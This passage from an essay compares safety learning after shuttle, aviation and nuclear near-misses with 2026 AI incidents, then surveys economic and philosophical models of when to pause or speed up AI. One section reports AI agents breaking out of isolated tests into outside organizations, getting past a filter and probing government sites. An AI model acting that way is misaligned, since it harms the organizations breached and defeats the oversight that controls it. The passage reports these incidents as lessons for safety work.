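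Dozens of safe landings were only weak evidence that foam loss was safe. Even if one in a hundred flights with foam loss ended in disaster, there would be a 40% chance that ninety such flights would all end safely. The pieces also varied in size and hit different places, so many of the earlier strikes showed little about what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing. After the accident, investigators ran a test that NASA could have done years earlier, firing foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

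While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for better pictures of the wing. Managers turned them down, and New Space Economy writes that this was partly because earlier foam strikes had caused no accident. Engineers had to show that the foam was dangerous, although the original rule required managers to show that it was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in its boosters on earlier flights, and engineers had gradually accepted the damage. NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two years after Challenger, but later came to accept foam damage in much the same way. The space historian Andrew Chaikin, writing about Columbia for NASA, says that "awareness has a shelf life". Dillon observes that only an occasional large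 failure renewed attention to anomalies in the shuttle programme.

How many near-misses people report depends on what their managers seem to want. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's research on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that NASA was less likely to report near-misses when it emphasized safety less. Reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the importance of the project. A drop in reports can therefore mean that fewer near-misses are happening or that people are reporting a smaller share of them.

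### How airlines learned

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

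In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on warnings from near-misses. Pilots, controllers and others send in confidential accounts of things that went wrong. Analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation involves a crime or an accident. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

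NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near-misses from pilots and others, for half a century. It has handled those reports well, so a lack of competence is a poor explanation for its failure to act on foam strikes before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA has no airline flights to keep on schedule and cannot punish pilots, so pilots have little reason to hide near-misses from it, and it has little reason to play them down. But the shuttle managers who judged the danger of foam strikes were also under pressure to launch.

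Airlines also had far more flights to learn from. Shuttles flew 113 times in 22 years, and American airlines make more flights than that in an hour. A fault that causes one accident in a million flights may produce hundreds of reports first, whereas a rare fault in a shuttle might appear only once before it killed someone, or not at all. Independent investigators also publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can then require every airline to make the same repair.

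Reporting doesn't explain all of the long fall in airline deaths, since engines, radar, training and cockpit warnings of approaching ground also improved. But people learned from reports and investigations which improvements to make, and nobody has shown how much each factor contributed.

Airlines are also prone to the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found in the laboratory. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used American data from 1990 to 2007 to see what improved airlines' later accident records. Airlines learned from accidents, both their own and other companies', and from near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

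A collision near Washington in January 2025 followed years of recorded near-misses that nobody had acted on. An army helicopter hit an airliner, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter route had stayed open even though the data on near-misses already existed. After the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, examined the airport's records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

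### Hotlines and locks

Governments learned from some nuclear near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send and translate, and Khrushchev broadcast his final offer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. Later agreements covered dangerous manoeuvres by warships and notification of missile tests.

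Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, mainly because allied troops or a rogue officer might have been able to take and use the weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years. The Air Force disputed this.

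A code does not prevent accidents like the one at Goldsboro, where the danger was a short circuit. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that a weapon in a crash or fire should have no more than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia developed two kinds of protection to meet it. A "strong link" blocks electricity from reaching the detonators unless it receives a complex signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs that fails in a fire before the strong link can. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1977, sixteen years after Goldsboro, and older bombs stayed in use for years after that.

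After the false alarm of 1979, NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility so that a test could no longer appear on the live screens. The response to the Norwegian rocket was weaker. American and Russian presidents agreed in 1998, and again in 2000, to create a joint centre to share data on missile launches, but it never opened.

These reforms worked best where engineers could identify a fault and their own government could pay to fix it. Secrecy made further reform difficult. While the files on Goldsboro and B-59 stayed closed, officers in other countries could not learn from those incidents, just as TWA's pilots could not learn from United's.

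### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers faced a similar challenge between July and September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that should have kept them isolated. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The break-ins were real security failures, and were near-misses only compared with the much worse things that capable systems might do.

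Much of the response resembled aviation's. OpenAI published an *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, which other developers can watch for in their own tests. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

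Other parts of this case are closer to NASA's. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so an incident without a victim to report it might have gone unnoticed for longer. Another agent got out within weeks of the first pause. The companies also decide for themselves when it is safe to resume, although they lose money and fall behind competitors while they wait. Shuttle managers had a similar conflict when they judged the risk from foam while trying to keep to a launch schedule.

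In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) argued that developers should report near-misses and learn how people prevented serious harm. Existing catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. He proposed the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. An auditor chosen by a company also does not do the same job as a neutral body that collects reports from all of them.

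Published reports and pauses are not enough to show which pattern the developers are following, because NASA also investigated thoroughly and stopped flying after each disaster. Its failure was to keep flying after a foam strike that had done no serious damage. OpenAI's September pause is more encouraging in this respect if, as the company says, the trigger was an agent that only sent questions to a chatbot. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI says it will resume when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place.

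## Weighing faster progress against the risk of catastrophe

Pausing a technology delays its benefits. If it would have cured a disease, some patients will die while they wait. Anyone deciding how fast to go has to compare that loss with the catastrophe a delay might prevent, and the answer depends heavily on whether the interests of future people count.

### The cost of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if civilization spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if people live for about a century, every second of delay in this expansion loses more than ten trillion potential lives. For minds that run on computers, his estimate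 of the loss is higher, at about 10²⁹ lives a second, because one star could power about 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷.

These numbers seem to favour going as fast as possible, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. A delay loses a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose people have a chance *p* of settling the supercluster, and their civilization would then last *L* years and be equally valuable in each of them. A delay of *d* years costs *p* × *d* years of that value. Raising the chance of success by Δ adds Δ × *L* years. The extra safety is worth the delay if

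*d* < Δ*L* / *p*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *L* is one billion, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which matches the figure in the paper. The number of people per star doesn't affect the comparison, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. Bostrom says that utilitarians should therefore prioritize reducing existential risk. This is close to "maxipok", his rule of thumb of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

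The argument assumes that future lives count fully, morally, so a happy life that never begins is a loss, however far in the future it would have been. People who aren't strict utilitarians can accept this too. They could value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they think that more of these things is better and that it doesn't matter when they exist.

Bostrom says the conclusion can hold under some discounting of the future, but not under a constant annual discount. At 1% a year, the whole future is worth only about 100 times as much as the first year, and a one-year delay reduces its value by 1%. If survival was already nearly certain, raising its probability by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about a year. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting. At 1% a year, one death today would matter more than a hundred deaths in the year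 2500, and it is hard to see why the date should matter that much.

### If only people now alive count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those now alive. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone, but the lives that would never begin don't add to the loss. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. He added that if some people now alive could survive long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, they would have a reason to want it soon, but they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

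About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose a technology would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, but might kill everyone instead. If a year of safety work would cut the risk of killing everyone from 10% to 9%, delaying the technology for that year would save about 80 million lives in expectation, more than the roughly 60 million people who would die during the delay. If the work would cut the risk only to 9.5%, the delay would save about 40 million lives, fewer than would be lost.

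The exact threshold is a little below 0.75 percentage points, because the people who die during the delay would have been saved only if the technology had worked. If the risk is still around 50% after the delay, the threshold is about 0.4 points. It also falls if the technology would prevent only some deaths. A longer pause would have to cut the risk by more, up to seven points for a ten-year delay.

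How much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to benefit someone varies with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so she gains from a one-year delay that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within a year would need a cut of up to 10 percentage points.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Critics had compared building it to Russian roulette. He thinks risky surgery for a fatal heart condition is a better comparison, because everyone now alive will die unless someone finds a way to stop ageing.

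He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

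which is true for any risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

At a 97% risk, almost every launch kills everybody, and life expectancy rises only because the few successes bring such long lives. A person can reasonably care about more than average lifespan. The choice is also artificial, because people could wait and make the system safer first.

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives some of the waiting times that maximize life expectancy.

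| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because it soon finishes the job. The assumptions behind the table imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

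(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when there is still about a 19% chance that everyone will die.

That result depends on a death rate that is too high for short delays. Bostrom divides one by the 40 years that the average person has left, which gives 2.5% a year. By his own count of daily deaths, the true rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are not close to death. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the launch risk from 19% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then about 11 years, compared with eight months in the table. The right answer is probably somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

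The best launch date also depends heavily on other assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year. The best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3% a year, they should wait 29 years, because distant centuries of life are worth less to them. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

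Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. He notes that few would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. But he assumes that this decline in value is fairly weak. Without discounting, a person with the preferences he assumes would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of living twice as long, which seems like much more risk than most people would take.

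### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The paper's main practical idea is that the value of a pause depends on when it happens. Before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers have to study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the work, so Bostrom expects rapid progress on safety that later slows down. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%.

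In many of these scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner, so that the rapid safety work can begin. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and on developers being able to stop once they reach AGI. He acknowledges that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a company acting alone could pause for only that long before a rival caught up. Speeding up without then being able to stop would increase the danger without providing the extra safety.

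Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early, achieve nothing, and make people less willing to pause later. It could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances very suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, nevertheless summarizes the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

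The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

Some readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online rejected its moral starting point. One argued that the conclusion follows almost automatically if only existing people's welfare counts and only AI can save them. He also pointed out that existing people care about what happens after they die. He said nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life.

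Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on the distant future, and that philosophers can usefully work out what a view implies without endorsing it. Another reader mentioned a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

The critics are right that the model leaves out existing people's wish for humanity to continue. The paper suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their parents to live, but the wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out in this way. It is a reason to wait longer even if only people now alive count. Nobody has measured how much extra risk of death people would accept to satisfy it.

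### How much risk wealth can justify

Longer life is only one possible benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. He describes a person's wellbeing in a year with a utility function that economists often use:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where *c* is what the person consumes. If γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes log *c*. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* is there to make life better than death.

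The curvature parameter γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones sets average American consumption at 1 and uses evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. With γ at 2, wellbeing is then 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth. That is only a sixth higher, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of death to get it. With γ at 1, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain death.

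In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. The loss is 1% of the value of a year of life, so people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer.

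| γ | Increase in consumption | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly, so another year of growth is worth the risk until people are 55 times as rich. If γ is 2 or 3, they are soon rich enough to have more to lose than to gain. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. The expected loss in the first year would be 2% of six years' consumption, or 12% of a year's consumption, for a gain of only 10%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, so the results show how sensitive the answer is and can't be used to decide how long to use AI.

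His second model has a single risk when people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth justifies a 7.1% risk. This is half the one-in-seven risk above because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the same benefit without AI.

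Longer lives change the answer because the limit on the value of consumption does not apply to extra years of life. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At Jones's discount rate, this increases the total value of the future by a third, enough to justify a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer. People who expect AI to bring only wealth should therefore be much more cautious than people who expect it to extend life, even if they agree about the danger.

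In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. With γ at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. One reason is that births per person stay constant in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that this assumption is not essential. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, the population also doubles, and a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk.

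Both versions compare developing AI now with a world where medicine never achieves the same life expectancy without it. If people could reach that life expectancy a century later by a safer route, taking the risk now would gain only a century of longer lives. In that case, someone who cares about the very long run should wait, as Astronomical Waste argues. Jones says he leaves out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse.

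Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses and spending on safety to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code for the pause decisions. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

### Whether growth can buy safety

A society that gives up a risky technology may still be in danger from others that already exist. Leopold Aschenbrenner explored this in a 2020 paper that he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Poor societies spend little on safety because their people badly need food and housing. As they grow richer, they spend more on it because, as in Jones's model, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more.

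Suppose the annual risk is 0.01% multiplied by the ratio of consumption to safety spending. A society that consumes 10 units and spends 1 on safety has an annual risk of 0.1%. If consumption grows to 40 units while safety spending stays at 1, the risk rises to 0.4%. If the society later consumes 120 units and spends 40 on safety, the risk falls to 0.03%. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop.

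Faster growth can make such a society safer overall, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. If the society spends a century at a risk of 0.4% a year, it has a 33% chance of being destroyed in that time. If it grows fast enough to get through this stage to a richer and safer one in 50 years, the chance is 18%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth typically increases the overall risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration is itself dangerous. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can make people both richer and safer.

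These exceptions may cover the cases that worry people most. Some risks come from taking a step rather than from the time spent afterwards. Hurrying would not have made the first atomic test safer, and it would have left the physicists less time to check their calculations. The 2024 result also concerns growth that speeds up all technologies equally. A race to build AI might speed up dangerous inventions more than protective ones, in which case getting richer sooner would not necessarily make people safer.

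The model also works only if someone can spend the money on safety. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, objects that countries, however rich, pay for wars and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The Cold War supports this objection, since the superpowers were among the richest societies in history and still spent trillions of dollars on nuclear weapons.

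If doubling both consumption and safety spending raises the risk of catastrophe, a growing society has to spend an ever larger share of its income on safety just to keep the risk constant. Aschenbrenner warned in a 2020 paper that if this effect is large and returns to research diminish quickly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert even with good policy.

### What a safer century is worth

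The 10-million-year figure in *Astronomical Waste* assumes that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will last for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out what happens without that assumption. Riley Harris (2023) explains his paper in *Summary: High risk, low reward*.

Suppose each century carries the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe, and each century that people survive has the value *v*. If they get through this century, they have a chance of 1 − *r* of getting through the next, (1 − *r*)² of getting through the next two, and so on. The expected value of getting through this one, including the century itself, is

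*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* / *r*.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of getting through rises by *fr*. The gain is

*fr* × *v* / *r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth this century raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and surviving is worth five centuries. If the risk is 1%, the same cut raises the chance by a tenth of a point, and surviving is worth a hundred centuries. Both cuts gain a tenth of a century's value. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

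Ten good years for everyone on Earth would still justify substantial work on safety. But the result undermines the idea that a greater danger makes this work astronomically valuable. If the risk is high in every century, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one. With a constant risk of 1% per century, removing one percentage point from this century's risk is worth one century, which is 100,000 times less than 10 million years.

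Reducing the risk can have astronomical value only if the danger is temporary, which is why the time of perils hypothesis matters so much. In the next table, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. The figures are in centuries of value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
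|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3.0 |

The period of danger has to be short, or humanity will probably die out before it ends. The risk afterwards also has to be extremely low, or the safe period will not last long. If the risk stays at 20%, the same effort is worth 0.1 centuries.

Several replies question Thorstad's simple assumptions. Later centuries may be worth more than this one, if people settle other planets or live better. If each century is worth *v* more than the last, the gain becomes *fv* / *r*. In the 20% case, that is 0.5 centuries, which is larger but not astronomical, and the gain shrinks as the risk rises. Faster growth in value would increase the gain further. People may also be able to reduce risk permanently. Halving a 20% risk in this century alone is worth half a century, but halving it in every century is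 worth five.

Defenders of a time of perils also have to explain why the danger would end. One explanation is the Kuznets curve, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model links risk to consumption, although the worst dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from new technology. Later work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly addresses this objection because it includes the risks of each level of technology, but it still depends on good policy. Another explanation is that settlements on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth. That would help more against a virus than against hostile AI, which could reach the settlements too. Superintelligent AI might also end the danger by helping people prevent wars and accidents, but people would first have to survive the risks of building it.

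Someone who is unsure does not have to assume that the risk is constant. If they give the best case in the table a 10% probability, they should value the cut in risk at about 16 centuries. Thorstad's result is therefore compatible with a very high value for reducing risk, but it shows that almost all of this value comes from the possibility of lasting safety. The evidence for that possibility is mostly theoretical.

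### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In the essay that attacks Bostrom's paper, Häggström also criticizes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for arguing in favour of speeding up AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their own successors. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

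Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to hold back a model. Donald Trump rejected restrictions altogether in remarks quoted in Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026), and later said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

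Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a product without an agreement, but not that companies will do so when a delay would mean losing their lead. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's request for coordination addresses this problem, since a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too.

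Counting only people now alive gives a rough test of his proposal. If AI would otherwise have ended all ordinary deaths two years sooner, which is an extreme assumption, a two-year delay would mean the deaths of about 1.5% of humanity. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to remove about a seventh of the risk of AI killing everyone if that risk is 10%, or about three-quarters if it is 2%. A slowdown would probably lead to far fewer deaths than this, because doctors and researchers could go on using existing AI, and new treatments take years to test and distribute. Someone who thinks the risk is around 10% therefore has a good case for the delay even without counting future generations. But the delay has to make AI safer, and it will do little if developers who ignore it catch up.

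OpenAI paused in September and shelved a release because of its own security incidents and test results, not because of an agreement with competitors. Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. Published accounts of the voluntary White House accord mention no limit on how fast AI may advance.

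Governments have tentatively begun the international part of the proposal. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries are due to hold their next exchange by November.

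## Visions of a very good future and their place beside survival

Governments that agree on little else can still agree to avoid a disaster, but agreeing on what to aim for afterwards is much harder. Several writers have described very good futures in the hope that readers will want to bring them about. Critics reply that such visions distract people from survival, or are dangerous in themselves.

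### What the visions contain

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes in the voice of a possible future self. The narrator asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, then says that ordinary life in Utopia is far better than that. To get there, people need technology to stop ageing and disease, expand their minds, and change their brains so that they can feel much greater well-being.

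The letter is an appeal rather than a forecast, and its narrator offers no blueprint or timetable. He advises people to go easy on engineering paradise until they are wise enough to do it properly, and fears that the pursuit of Utopia "will bring out the worst in you". But he also encourages haste by defining guilt in Utopia as knowing that people could have created it sooner. Bostrom had already argued in Astronomical Waste that safety matters far more than speed.

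In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks whether people would still have anything worthwhile to do if technology could do everything for them. Machines would take over paid work and remove the point of much that people do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might be better than a parent at raising a child. Bostrom's answers include pleasure, rich experience, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves, as in games. Some traditions and relationships, such as friendships, also require a particular person, whom a robot could not replace. He assumes that people have already dealt with the dangers, so the book can help readers decide whether success would be worth having, but not whether it is likely.

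In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines AI that is more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. People could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps live to about 150.

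Amodei says he is describing what could happen if everything goes right. He argues that even with very intelligent machines, progress would have to wait for experiments and clinical trials. He is more confident that AI could produce the inventions than that poor countries would share the benefits. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, so he wants a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in developing it. His optimism is conditional, although his company sells the technology.

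He wrote about the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. AI systems could act against people, help small groups kill on a huge scale, or help a government or company seize power. They could also put many people out of work, and such rapid change could do harm that nobody foresees. His remedies include better ways of training and inspecting AI systems, laws that require companies to disclose risks, and limits on selling advanced chips to autocracies. He then considered it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially, but eight months later he called for a slowdown.

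### Existential hope

Most research on the long-run future concerns what could ruin it. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) introduced the term "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good happening. They measure how good it is by expected value.

Anders Sandberg, in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, quotes a definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. An "existential eucatastrophe" is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a story.

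Suppose a very good future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and people have a 30% chance of reaching the good one, so the expected value is 30. If a worldwide tyranny takes over and leaves only a 2% chance of reaching it, the expected value falls to 2. That is an existential catastrophe on the new definition, even if people are lucky and overthrow the tyranny later. On Bostrom's older definition the loss has to be permanent, so if people escaped, no existential catastrophe would have happened.

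An event that raised the chance of a good future from 30% to 90% would triple the expected value, and so would be a eucatastrophe. Such an event might be a political change that made governments take the long run seriously. But if the chance were already 60%, no event could double the expected value. In this sense, people who already expect things to go well have the least room for existential hope.

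In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves describes eucatastrophes as events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad. The tyranny in the example lowers the expected value by 28 points, so an equally good event would raise it from 30 to 58. Whether that increase counts as "much more" is a matter of judgement.

One reader in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* doubted that the new term would help. He wrote that when someone creates a powerful AI, people should cooperate to reduce the risk and settle for a good enough result, rather than quarrel while each tries to create a personal eucatastrophe. Someone replied that people who focus on risks may consider only direct ways of reducing them, when aiming for a good intermediate state might be better.

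### Survival first

Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It works best if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because the difference in value between the two groups is then much larger than the differences within each group.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi challenge this picture in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Forethought is a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and with it, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the expected value of the future in each case if people avoid one. The action's total effect is

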